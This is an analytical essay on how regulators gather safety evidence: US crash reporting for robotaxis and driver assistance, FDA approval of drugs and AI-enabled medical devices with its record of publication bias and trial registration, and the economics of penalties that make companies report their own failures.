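The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a typical narrative, from June 2026. An SUV travelling at high speed hit a Waymo car that had stopped at a red light in Scottsdale, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries. The public text omits the street names but otherwise describes the crash clearly.

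### What NHTSA changed in 2025

The third amendment extended the reporting deadline from one day to five for crashes that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user. Companies had complained that the one-day deadline required them to keep staff on call every weekend and holiday. NHTSA agreed to the change, partly because its own follow-up often began several days after a report arrived.

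Carmakers no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed a tow. The order used to cover every automated-driving crash, however slight. When several companies share responsibility for a vehicle, only one now has to report a crash, unless another has materially different information.

In a less noticeable change, companies no longer file a report confirming that they had no crashes in a given month. This saves paperwork, but a missing report could now mean either that there was no crash or that the company failed to report one. California's 2026 rules, by contrast, require companies to report "none" explicitly during testing.

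### The 2026 renewal

A federal agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect information like this, and nobody has to answer a request that lacks it. The budget office last approved collection of the crash reports in March 2023, for three years. In March 2026 NHTSA announced that it would seek another three years, and it received fourteen comments, most of them supportive. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), dated 26 May, NHTSA rejected all the proposed changes and invited another 30 days of comments to the budget office. Companies were still filing in the autumn. The Machine Record has a Waymo report on a September crash in Atlanta. The order itself runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent regulation.

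Consumer Reports (2026), the nonprofit product-testing organisation, supported renewing the order but wanted it to be stricter. It argued that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to keep the description of a crash on a public road confidential. Its larger complaint was that a company has to report only the crashes it hears about, so it can avoid reporting crashes by not collecting data on them.

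Consumer Reports cited two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford's cars were already sending the company data on the system's performance, but Ford had not designed its data-sharing programmes to transmit crash data. It learned of the first crash, in San Antonio, two weeks later from a social media post, and of the second, in Philadelphia, a month later, when federal accident investigators contacted it.

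Polinsky and Shavell described this problem with disclosure duties. Consumer Reports proposed requiring any company that can receive data from its cars to identify and report crashes. That would remove most of the advantage of not looking for crashes, because few carmakers would give up data they use for development to avoid crash reports. NHTSA kept its existing definition of notice, replying that it already covers information in any form. That reply doesn't address the BlueCruise case, in which Ford had no information at all for weeks.

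The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most cars sold in the United States, opposed renewing the order in its current form. It said NHTSA had underestimated the work of complying, because a carmaker must check every crash it hears about to see whether the order applies. Driver assistance that steers and controls speed was available in about half of new cars by the 2025 model year, so the number of crashes to check keeps growing.

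NHTSA expects the reports to take 19,208 hours a year, at a labour cost of about $2.4 million for the whole industry. The alliance is right that this estimate leaves out the time companies spend checking crashes they don't end up reporting. It cites about 18,000 injury, death and property claims that carmakers sent to NHTSA each year under older rules. If each took an hour to check, the total cost would roughly double, to less than $5 million a year. That is small for an industry of this size, though the cost could be higher if many cases need repeated checks.

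The alliance also wanted to end reporting for driver assistance, arguing that NHTSA can use owners' complaints and its older reporting system instead. But NHTSA created the order because the older system didn't give it timely information about these crashes, and the agency says reports on driver assistance have informed many investigations.

The alliance also proposed shortening the 30-second window to five seconds, as in a United Nations regulation on driver assistance. If a system disengages in a bend and the driver, unsure who is steering, leaves the road eight seconds later, a five-second rule would not cover the crash. NHTSA kept the longer window for this reason, citing the time a handover takes and the confusion it can cause. Some of the extra crashes will be entirely the driver's fault, but investigators can exclude those after reading the reports, whereas they can't study crashes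 that nobody reported.

### What the count leaves out

According to the California State Assembly's paper, companies reported 927 crashes of automated vehicles in the twelve months to June 2026. Since 2021 they had reported 218 crashes with injuries, 183 of them minor and seven serious, and two deaths. California had the most crashes, 1,352, followed by Arizona with 435 and Texas with 237.

For driver assistance, NHTSA expects about 3,704 new reports a year from 43 manufacturers, which it says matches what it has been receiving. That is four times the Assembly's figure for automated vehicles, even though the reporting rule for driver assistance is narrower. The difference doesn't show that driver assistance is more dangerous, because far more cars have it and nobody reports how far they drive with it on.

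NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the data, warns of several distortions. The most serious is that companies differ in their telemetry, the data their vehicles send back automatically. A robotaxi operator usually knows about a crash within moments. The maker of a privately owned car may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it, and the owner may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on. A company with better telemetry will therefore report more crashes even if its cars are no more dangerous.

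The database can also contain several entries for one crash, because companies file updates and two companies may have different information about it. NHTSA adds a code to link these entries, but the code can fail if the vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong. Some companies have also mistakenly filed driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse.

First reports are often incomplete. A company can learn from a car's signal that an airbag inflated without knowing whether the driver was hurt. It must send a correction if it learns more, but it has no duty to investigate. Reports can also contain small errors. Waymo's report on the Scottsdale crash, for example, lists the city as being in California instead of Arizona. Some commenters asked for independent verification, but NHTSA refused because it would delay the reports. That is reasonable for reports meant to give early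 warning, though NHTSA could still audit a sample afterwards.

Finally, companies don't have to say how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so the reports have no exposure denominator.

These distortions can combine. Suppose two carmakers sell driver assistance to similar customers, who use it on similar roads. Maker A's cars send a signal after every serious crash, while maker B relies on its customers to call and learns of half of its serious crashes. For ten of A's crashes, the software supplier files a second report.

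| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the system on | 20 million | 5 million |
| Crashes that meet the criteria | 40 | 20 |
| True crashes per million miles | 2 | 4 |
| Crashes the maker hears about | 40 | 10 |
| Reports in the database | 50 | 10 |
| Reports per million miles | 2.5 | 2 |

Maker A's system is twice as safe as Maker B's, but it has five times as many reports. Dividing by mileage removes most of the difference, but A still looks worse. Removing duplicates as well makes the two makers equal, at 2 reports per million miles. An analyst could not tell that A is safer without knowing how many crashes B never heard about.

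### Choosing a denominator

*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's service with its purpose-built robotaxi. Without mileage, that number is as hard to interpret as Zoox's ten.

Crash rates are usually calculated per mile because most crashes become more likely the farther a car drives, but some risks depend on other things, such as the number of trips. Suppose each robotaxi trip carries a one in 100,000 chance that a passenger will open the door into a cyclist. A fleet that drives a million miles in two-mile trips will have about five such accidents, and one that drives the same distance in ten-mile trips will have about one. The first fleet's rate per mile is five times the second's, although the risk on each trip is the same, so this kind of accident is better measured per trip.

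Mileage also needs a breakdown by type of road. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 536 driver-assistance crashes on highways and 414 elsewhere in which airbags inflated from January to September 2026. The total was about 2.7 times as high as a year earlier. Motorhead says that crashes rose faster than mileage and that Tesla's customers were using the system more on city streets. City streets made up 42% of the system's miles in an October report, up from 36% a year before.

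City driving is harder, but the newsletter's figures suggest that the shift toward it explains little of the worse overall crash rate. If 42% of the miles in those nine months were off the highway, the crash rate there was only about 7% higher than on highways, so a shift of six percentage points would barely change the average. The worse rate would need another explanation, such as different drivers, better detection of crashes or a real decline in safety.

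NHTSA declined to collect mileage under the order. It described the reports as an "early-warning mechanism" for defects, not a scorecard, and said it could ask for mileage when it investigates a company. The carmakers' alliance complains that the data lack this context, but its recommended changes don't include reporting mileage.

The agency's objection is stronger for driver assistance than for robotaxis, because some carmakers can't tell how far their customers drive with the system on. Robotaxi operators know their mileage precisely, and California already collects it. Reporting their monthly mileage in each state would add almost no work for them and would make the federal crash counts much more useful.

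### How many miles without a death?

Deaths are so rare that, even with perfect reporting and exact mileage, it takes an enormous amount of driving to learn much about them. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no worse than the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

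Suppose deaths happen independently at an average rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). If a fleet has driven so far that this chance would be only 5% at the benchmark rate, its clean record is good evidence that its true rate is lower. So the required distance is the solution of

e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives n = −ln(0.05) / λ.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −2.996, and λ is 1.09 / 100,000,000. Dividing 2.996 by this rate gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

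The benchmark has changed since then. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates that the death rate in the first half of 2026 was the second lowest on record. With a lower death rate as the benchmark, a fleet must drive more miles to pass the test. At one death per 100 million miles, it would need 300 million miles.

Each death raises the mileage a fleet needs to support the same conclusion against the 1.09 benchmark, to about 435 million miles after one death and about 578 million after two. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles by June 2026 are close to the minimum only if there are no deaths to count. The national benchmark also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor match for robotaxis that mostly drive in cities.

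A fleet whose true death rate is half the benchmark can easily fail the test, because it has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Measuring the rate takes many more miles than showing that it is below a limit. Estimating it to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

If a fleet kills people at ten times the benchmark rate, there is a 95% chance of at least one death in its first 27.5 million miles. Surveillance can therefore detect a very dangerous product fairly quickly, though only after it has killed people. Showing that a product is acceptably safe takes far longer.

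Rarer, more severe harms are even harder to rule out. Suppose a faulty fleet-wide update kills 100 people once every 10 billion miles on average. That is one death per 100 million miles, nearly the rate for human drivers, yet a fleet would have a 97% chance of driving 275 million miles without such an event. The fleet would need to drive about 30 billion miles without one to show with 95% confidence that these events are no more frequent than this.

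The calculation also assumes that the fleet stays the same, but companies change their software often, and miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one. A regulator concerned about rare disasters will have to rely on other evidence, such as less serious crashes that share a cause with fatal ones, deliberate tests of dangerous situations, and the reasoning in a safety case.

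### Investigations that used the reports

The order has worked better for flagging possible defects. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after its staff found four reports of cars that crashed with "Full Self-Driving" on after entering an area where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Local police would have had little reason to connect four crashes in different places, and NHTSA didn't need a crash rate to suspect that the cameras had trouble in poor visibility.

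All four crashes in the investigation involved a Level 2 driver-assistance system. The agency would lose reports of crashes like these if it stopped collecting reports on driver assistance, as the carmakers' alliance recommends.

According to the California State Assembly's paper, NHTSA investigated Cruise after complaints about needless hard braking and several rear-end collisions. The agency closed the case in August 2024, after Cruise recalled its software to correct the fault. Complaints contributed to the case, so the outcome can't be attributed to crash reports alone, but at the time Cruise had to report every such collision to NHTSA.

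The $1,000 threshold added in 2025 could delay the discovery of a fault like Cruise's, because several harmless bumps from behind can be the first sign that a car brakes for no reason. NHTSA replies that reports of minor collisions had rarely been useful and that it can also learn of problems from complaints and the news. Little information may be lost in practice, since the alliance itself says that repairs to a car full of sensors can easily cost more than $1,000 after a slight collision.

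The agency also declined to collect reports of near misses because they would mean extra work for companies, so the order still does not cover needless stops without an impact.

### When compliance data are mistaken for evaluation

Lin and colleagues argue that people repeatedly misuse this kind of data. A regulator collects reports to find defects or check that companies follow the rules, and others then use them to rank products. The ranking can be wrong even if every number is accurate. They say an evaluator should start with a claim, such as "this system injures fewer people than that one on city streets", and then ask what data would support it. Most readers of a public database instead start with the available numbers and look for a claim they seem to support.

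One proposal is an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the assumptions behind a comparison. It must explain why the recorded event is a good measure of the ability in question, since a low crash count may reflect a cautious choice of routes rather than good driving. It must also define the exposure and the places and conditions to which the conclusion applies, and describe how crashes enter the data, who controls the records, who chose the benchmark and who can check the work.

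For the two invented carmakers, the contract would require an analyst to disclose that B hears about only half its crashes, or admit that the proportion is unknown. If it is unknown, the reports can't be used to rank the two systems. An analyst could still make progress by comparing only crashes that both companies are sure to detect, or by checking a sample of police reports for crashes that B missed.

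Lin and colleagues present the contract as a concept and haven't tested it on a real dataset. Much of it overlaps with the RAVE checklist. Their most useful addition is the advice that, before a system goes into use, companies and regulators should decide which comparisons they will want, so that someone records the exposure from the start.

Insurers face the same problem when they set prices. Washington (2026) reported in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that NAMIC, a trade group for American insurers, wanted credible claims data before its members priced automated miles differently from human ones. Insurers need to know how often losses occur, how large they are, what caused them and what repairs cost. Crash reports only partly show how often losses occur and what caused them, and an insurer that set its prices by counting these reports would charge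 maker A's customers more than maker B's.

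## What approval has done to the evidence on drugs and medical devices

Medicine has a much longer record of safety regulation than automated driving. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires trials on patients before a company can sell a new drug, but it lets most medical devices onto the market because they resemble older ones. If approval improves evidence, companies should know more about drugs than about devices.

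### What a drug maker must show

A company first tests a new drug in animals and needs the FDA's permission before giving it to people. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II trials look for a benefit in a fairly small group of patients. Phase III trials test the drug on many more patients, typically by assigning them at random to the drug or a placebo. Before each trial, the company names the primary outcome it will use to judge the results, such as survival or a score on a depression scale. After the trials, it sends the FDA the results and manufacturing data. The law requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works, and for decades the agency generally expected two convincing trials.

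*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) argues that mandatory testing and the power to refuse a product reinforce each other. The FDA can insist on a particular kind of trial because the company can't sell the drug without one. The company also tests more than it otherwise would, because the agency's standard is usually higher than its own. The FDA knows which trials are under way, so a company can't hide a bad result by pretending it never ran the test. Drug companies earn most of their profit from new products, so they have another reason to keep the agency's trust.

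AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's view that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. That is plausible, but the effect of approval is hard to separate from the effect of scientific progress. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA's standards developed alongside pharmacology and experimental methods, and that cancer researchers shaped the agency's idea of testing in phases. Some of the improvement in evidence would probably have happened without an approval requirement.

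### Clearance by similarity

Most devices that need the FDA's permission go through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market the same way, so a chain of comparisons can lead back to a device that nobody tested rigorously on patients. Lee, Kramer and colleagues note in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 510(k) clearance does not require prospective human testing, in which researchers recruit patients and then follow them.

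Makers of AI-enabled devices rarely use the stricter routes to market. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* sorted 691 such devices from 1995 to 2023 by the route they took.

| Route | What the manufacturer must show | AI-enabled devices |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | 668 |
| De Novo | A new kind of device is safe and effective in its own right | 20 |
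| Premarket approval | Clinical evidence supports the safety and effectiveness of a high-risk device | 3 |

The FDA authorised a record 331 AI-enabled devices in 2025, according to MedTech Dive. Its list of these devices had reached 1,614 by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Most of them analyse medical images.

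In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI-enabled device on the market by December 2025. They linked 34 devices, or 2.5%, to a registered trial. Of those 34, twelve had posted results, and three had a trial whose main outcome directly affected patients, such as death, serious illness or a return to hospital.

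Other researchers find much more testing. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices (56%) and none for 218. The information was missing for the other 180. Much of the gap between 56% and 2.5% comes from what counts as evidence. Manufacturers usually test the software on stored scans or records from past patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* identified how the data were collected for 305 devices, and for 252 of them the data were entirely retrospective. Abulibdeh and colleagues also searched for registration numbers in the FDA's summaries of 510(k) clearances, so their count of three is a minimum and could easily have missed a trial that began after clearance.

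Retrospective tests have some value for software because researchers can run it on old scans, whereas they can't give a new drug to last year's patients. If a program only has to measure a fracture, stored images may be enough to test it. But a more accurate reading doesn't always lead to better health. Similarly, a large trial found in 1991 that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats also increased deaths.

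The contrast between drugs and devices can't prove that the approval rule caused the difference in evidence. Drugs and image-reading software carry different risks, and too few AI-enabled devices took the stricter routes for a useful comparison among them. Abulibdeh and colleagues also had no comparison group of devices without AI. They suggest other reasons for the lack of trials: insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not they improve health, investors reward clearance, and the software may change before a trial ends.

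Device makers are free to run large trials to win customers from their rivals, but hardly any have done so. This suggests that competition alone rarely produces the most expensive kind of evidence.

It is less clear whether thin evidence leads to worse products. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices with no clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But recall rates differed more by product type, at 12.1% for devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for product type and other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no study and 3.7% if it had one. The uncertainty ranges for those two estimates overlap almost completely.

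### Trials the FDA saw and doctors did not

Drug approval gives researchers an unusual way to measure selective disclosure, because the FDA's files contain trials that never appeared in a journal. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used those files to identify 74 trials of twelve antidepressants in 12,564 patients, then searched for the matching publications.

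The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that the researchers thought conveyed a positive result, and only 3 were published as failures. A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 48 apparent successes out of 51, or 94%, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive. The published results also made the drugs look 32% more effective on average than the FDA's data did.

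The comparison uses the same trials on both sides, so differences between companies, drugs or patients can't explain why the results looked so much better in the journals than in the files. It doesn't show who was responsible, since companies may not have submitted their unsuccessful trials or editors may have rejected them. It also doesn't show that the drugs were useless, because they still beat the placebo on average when the researchers included every trial.

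Approval therefore got companies to run trials and report them to the regulator, but it didn't get the results to doctors. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, a 2008 analysis of six antidepressants, used FDA reviews obtained through a freedom-of-information request, but even those omitted the average improvement for nine trials in which the drug had failed to beat the placebo.

Antidepressants may be an unusually bad case. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* applied the same method to drugs for schizophrenia. It found that 17% of trials were unpublished, but that the published record exaggerated the drugs' benefits only slightly, and that chance could explain the difference.

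### How many tries produced two passes?

The successes a company reports are weaker evidence when its failures are hidden. In the earlier example, a safe product passes a test 90% of the time, an unsafe one passes 30% of the time, and a new product has even odds of being safe. An unsafe product therefore passes both of two tests 9% of the time.

Now suppose the company runs five tests and reports only the ones the product passes. An unsafe product fails all five with probability 0.7⁵, or 16.8%, and passes exactly one with probability 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or 36.0%. In the remaining 47% of cases, the company has at least two passes to report.

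| Tests run | Chance that an unsafe product has two passes to show | Chance that a product with two passes to show is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 90% |
| 3 | 22% | 82% |
| 5 | 47% | 68% |
| 10 | 85% | 54% |

If the regulator saw all five results, two passes and three failures, it would put the chance that the product is safe at under 3%. Two passes can therefore justify high confidence or almost none, depending on how many tests the company ran and how the others turned out.

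The FDA approved the antidepressant vilazodone in January 2011 with seven trials on file, two positive and five negative. Only the two positive trials were published. On a standard scale of effect size, where 0.2 counts as small, the drug's benefit was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's data.

The five failures don't prove that vilazodone does nothing. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of beating the placebo in any one trial, it will do so in at least two out of seven trials about once in 83 attempts, compared with once in 1,600 for two out of two. Some of the failed trials also tested doses that the FDA did not approve. A regulator could reasonably accept the drug on this record, but a doctor choosing between antidepressants would want to know about all seven trials.

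### What registration changed

Public registration is meant to show how many trials a company has started. The US government launched its register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. From 2005, leading medical journals would publish a trial only if researchers had registered it in advance, and a 2007 law made it compulsory to register many trials and report their results.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the 2008 study to check whether reporting had improved. They examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with 11% of negative trials of the older drugs. The exaggeration of the drugs' effects had halved.

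Six of the 30 trials on their list were never published, and none of the six has a registration number. All 22 trials with a number were published, although the company behind two negative ones published them only as a pooled analysis with a favourable result. But five of the six unpublished trials tested vilazodone, so one company's habits could account for most of the link between registration and publication. Lawsuits and the publicity around the 2008 findings may also have made companies more careful.

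Registration can also prevent a researcher from switching outcomes. If a trial of a useless treatment measures 20 independent outcomes, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look that way. A researcher who is free to choose the main outcome after the trial can report that outcome as a success.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication.

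Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a measure of heart health that the researchers had not declared as their main outcome. If those researchers had been free to present it as the main one afterwards, they could have claimed success in about half of the later trials, close to the 57% of the earlier period.

This is suggestive, but registration began at the same time as other changes around 2000, and there are no registered trials from before then, or unregistered ones from after, to compare. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't infer causation.

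The share of trials showing a benefit fell even among those whose main outcome was death, heart attacks or similar events. In a rough sorting of the listed trials, 7 of the 14 early trials with such outcomes showed a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones. Many of the early trials measured blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival, but the move to harder outcomes doesn't explain the decline.

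Registration also needs enforcement. Turner and colleagues reported that the government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected from trial sponsors that didn't post results as the 2007 law required.

### Why late trials succeed more often

Honest research can produce a high success rate that looks like cheating. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) analysed 12,621 results from 4,977 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, using each result's p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the drug were no better than the comparison. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%.

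Adda and colleagues found no cluster of p-values just below 0.05. Such a cluster appears in the journals of several academic fields, and would be expected here if companies commonly adjusted their data to reach statistical significance. The researchers first removed the results of Colgate-Palmolive, which had entered a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results, apparently by mistake. Those results would otherwise have looked like strong evidence of manipulation.

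They did find that 70.6% of companies' Phase III results were significant, compared with 45.7% in Phase II. For trials by universities, government agencies and other sponsors outside industry, the figure was about 35% in both phases.

A company can produce a jump like this by dropping its weaker drugs. Suppose 100 drugs finish Phase II, 46 of them with significant results. The company continues with half of those 46 and a sixth of the other 54, which leaves 23 drugs with significant results and 9 without. If each drug performs the same way in Phase III, the success rate will rise from 46% to 72% (23 out of 32), although nobody has hidden or altered anything.

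To measure how much of the real jump came from such choices, Adda and colleagues matched Phase II trials to later trials of the same drug for the same condition. For the ten largest companies, decisions to drop drugs explained all but 3.4 of the jump's 21.9 percentage points. For smaller companies, 18.4 of the 25.8 points remained unexplained. The number of Phase III results from smaller companies also rose suddenly at the 5% significance threshold, which would be expected if they were leaving some failures unreported.

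Smaller companies have less reputation to lose, so this fits the idea that a company behaves better when it expects to face the regulator again. But the researchers infer concealment from what their calculation can't explain, and the calculation assumes that a drug will do as well in Phase III as in Phase II. Phase III trials are usually larger, which makes a real effect easier to detect, but some drugs reach Phase III because of a lucky Phase II result and then do worse. These errors bias the calculation in opposite directions, and their net effect is unknown.

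The study also can't show what registration achieved, because most of its data come from after the 2007 law. Adda and colleagues warn that stricter disclosure could discourage companies from running trials, as Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts, and they call for research to measure that effect.

### After the product is on sale

The FDA often approves a drug on the condition that the company keeps studying it. Under accelerated approval, the agency can accept an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and require a trial afterwards to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. The company then has little to gain from finishing the trial quickly, because it is already selling the drug and a bad result could end those sales. Patients may also refuse to join a trial in which they might get a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug.

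The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, under its accelerated programme in 2011. Results from the confirmatory trial, reported in 2019, showed that the drug didn't work, but the agency didn't remove it from the market until 2023, after the manufacturer had contested the withdrawal. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

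For devices, the FDA relies heavily on a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to it, while doctors and patients may report if they choose. For many devices, the manufacturer can send a grouped summary of malfunctions instead of a report on each one. Like the federal crash reports, the database doesn't record how many devices are in use or how often they are used.

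Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the public safety notices of 18 European countries for their 903 AI-enabled devices and found nothing about 826 of them. Manufacturers nevertheless recalled 22 of those 826, more than half of the 43 devices recalled in all. An empty record could mean that a device is safe, that few hospitals use it, or that nobody noticed or reported its mistakes.

Mistakes by diagnostic software are especially easy to miss. If a program overlooks a tumour, the patient's later decline looks like the ordinary course of the disease. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an outside study of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that more than half of US hospitals had used to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software missed 67% of patients with sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. The researchers could establish this only because they checked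 the records of every patient, including those for whom the software had raised no alert.

Some faults also can't appear before release. The most common problem reported for the recalled AI-enabled devices was that people had used them in ways the manufacturer didn't expect. A test on stored scans has no users, so it can't reveal this problem.

### The cost of waiting

Critics of approval argue that requiring evidence of this quality causes too many deaths, because patients go without useful drugs while companies test them. Regulators hear less about these deaths than about those caused by harmful drugs they approve, because patients who die waiting for a useful drug rarely know that it exists. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after Congress began to require proof of effectiveness in 1962, and that the losses to patients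 far outweighed the gains. Later researchers found that new drugs had also become scarcer in other countries, so the law was probably responsible for only part of the decline.

As with lenient approval in general, much depends on how soon surveillance would catch a harmful product. Suppose a new drug has a 70% chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 30% chance of causing 1,000 deaths a year, and a two-year trial would settle the question. Waiting for the trial loses an expected 0.7 × 2,000 = 1,400 lives. If a harmful drug would otherwise stay on sale for five years, the trial saves an expected 0.3 × 5,000 = 1,500 lives, slightly more than the delay loses. If surveillance would catch the drug in two years, the trial saves only 600, and the critics are right that waiting does more harm than good.

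Their argument is therefore strongest where surveillance works well. The record of follow-up trials and device reports suggests it often doesn't. The AI Now Institute, which is sympathetic to approval, says the FDA's power to act drops significantly once a product is on the market. It also concedes some of the critics' points, including that the cost of approval limits competition and that the fees companies pay for reviews give them leverage over the agency.

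Carpenter and Ezell attribute most of the cost to the required experiments, not to the agency's decision, so faster paperwork would save little. A large saving would require smaller or fewer trials. The evidence from trials can also be worth far more than it costs. Kaplan and Irvin cite an estimate that a publicly funded trial of hormone therapy for women after menopause returned about $140 for every dollar spent. The trial found that the treatment could cause harm, but only after it had been in wide use for years.

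A compromise is to demand evidence in stages. For AI-enabled devices, Abulibdeh and colleagues propose tests on varied stored data before clearance, a study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and a trial of at least 2,000 patients afterwards. In a discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asks how it should evaluate devices that use generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards. It had not authorised any such devices by September 2026.

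The staged plan delays the most informative trial until the manufacturer has the least reason to finish it. The FDA would have more leverage if the manufacturer had to complete the trial and publish the result by a fixed date or lose its clearance.

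## When a company gains by reporting its own failures

A reporting rule is incentive-compatible if a company that discovers a failure in its own product is no worse off reporting it than keeping quiet. Whether a rule meets that standard depends on four quantities.

Let r be the sanction the company receives after an honest report, and let L be its other losses from reporting, such as lost customers, lawsuits or help to competitors. If it keeps quiet, the regulator finds out anyway with probability p. The company then loses s, which includes the penalty for concealment and everything else that discovery costs it. A company that cares only about money will report if

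r + L ≤ p × s.

Suppose the regulator discovers 10% of unreported failures and fines the company $1 million for each, the most that California's frontier AI law allows per violation. Not reporting a failure then costs the company $100,000 on average, so it will withhold any report that would cost it more than that.

Now suppose the failure costs the company a permit worth $100 million, whether the company reports it or an investigator finds it. Reporting the failure costs the full $100 million, while concealing it costs an average of p × $100 million, which is less whenever the detection rate p is below one. Even if the regulator catches 99% of concealed failures, the company saves an average of $1 million by saying nothing.

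To give companies a financial reason to report their failures, the regulator has to add a separate penalty for concealing them. The penalty is $100 million × (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of concealed failures the regulator catches. That comes to about $11 million if p is 90%, $100 million if it is 50%, and $900 million if it is 10%. Many companies would go bankrupt before paying the full $900 million.

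Making all the penalties harsher doesn't encourage companies to report their failures. If a company pays $200,000 for a failure it reports and $1 million for one it is caught concealing, and the detection rate is 10%, concealment is cheaper by $100,000 on average. Doubling both penalties makes it cheaper by $200,000. The gap between the two penalties matters more than their size. With a $1 million penalty for concealment and a 10% detection rate, the penalty for a reported failure has to be at least $900,000 lower for reporting to cost no more than concealment.

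### Does a lower penalty weaken deterrence?

Reducing the penalty for companies that report their own failures need not make them less careful. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show this in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their model, people who report a harmful act pay r. The authority examines everyone else with probability p and fines those it catches s. If it sets r equal to p × s, people who report pay a certain penalty equal to the average fine they would have faced by not reporting.

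With the figures above, that penalty is $100,000. A company that would save $80,000 by skipping a safety inspection does the inspection under either system. A company that would save $150,000 skips it under either system, but with self-reporting it also tells the authority. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to investigate companies that have confessed. Kaplow and Shavell note that the same reasoning applies to accidents, for example when a factory takes precautions against a chemical leak and reports any leak that still occurs.

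The objection does apply to bigger discounts. If the sanction after a report were only $20,000, the first company would skip the inspection, report itself and keep $60,000. Reducing the sanction to p × s leaves deterrence unchanged, but reducing it further weakens deterrence.

The fine should be smaller if reporting also causes the company other losses. If a report costs it $30,000 in lost business, a fine of $70,000 brings the total to the same $100,000. If the lost business comes to $150,000, the company will stay silent even with no fine. The regulator would then have to catch more concealment, punish it more heavily, pay for reports or find a way to make them less damaging.

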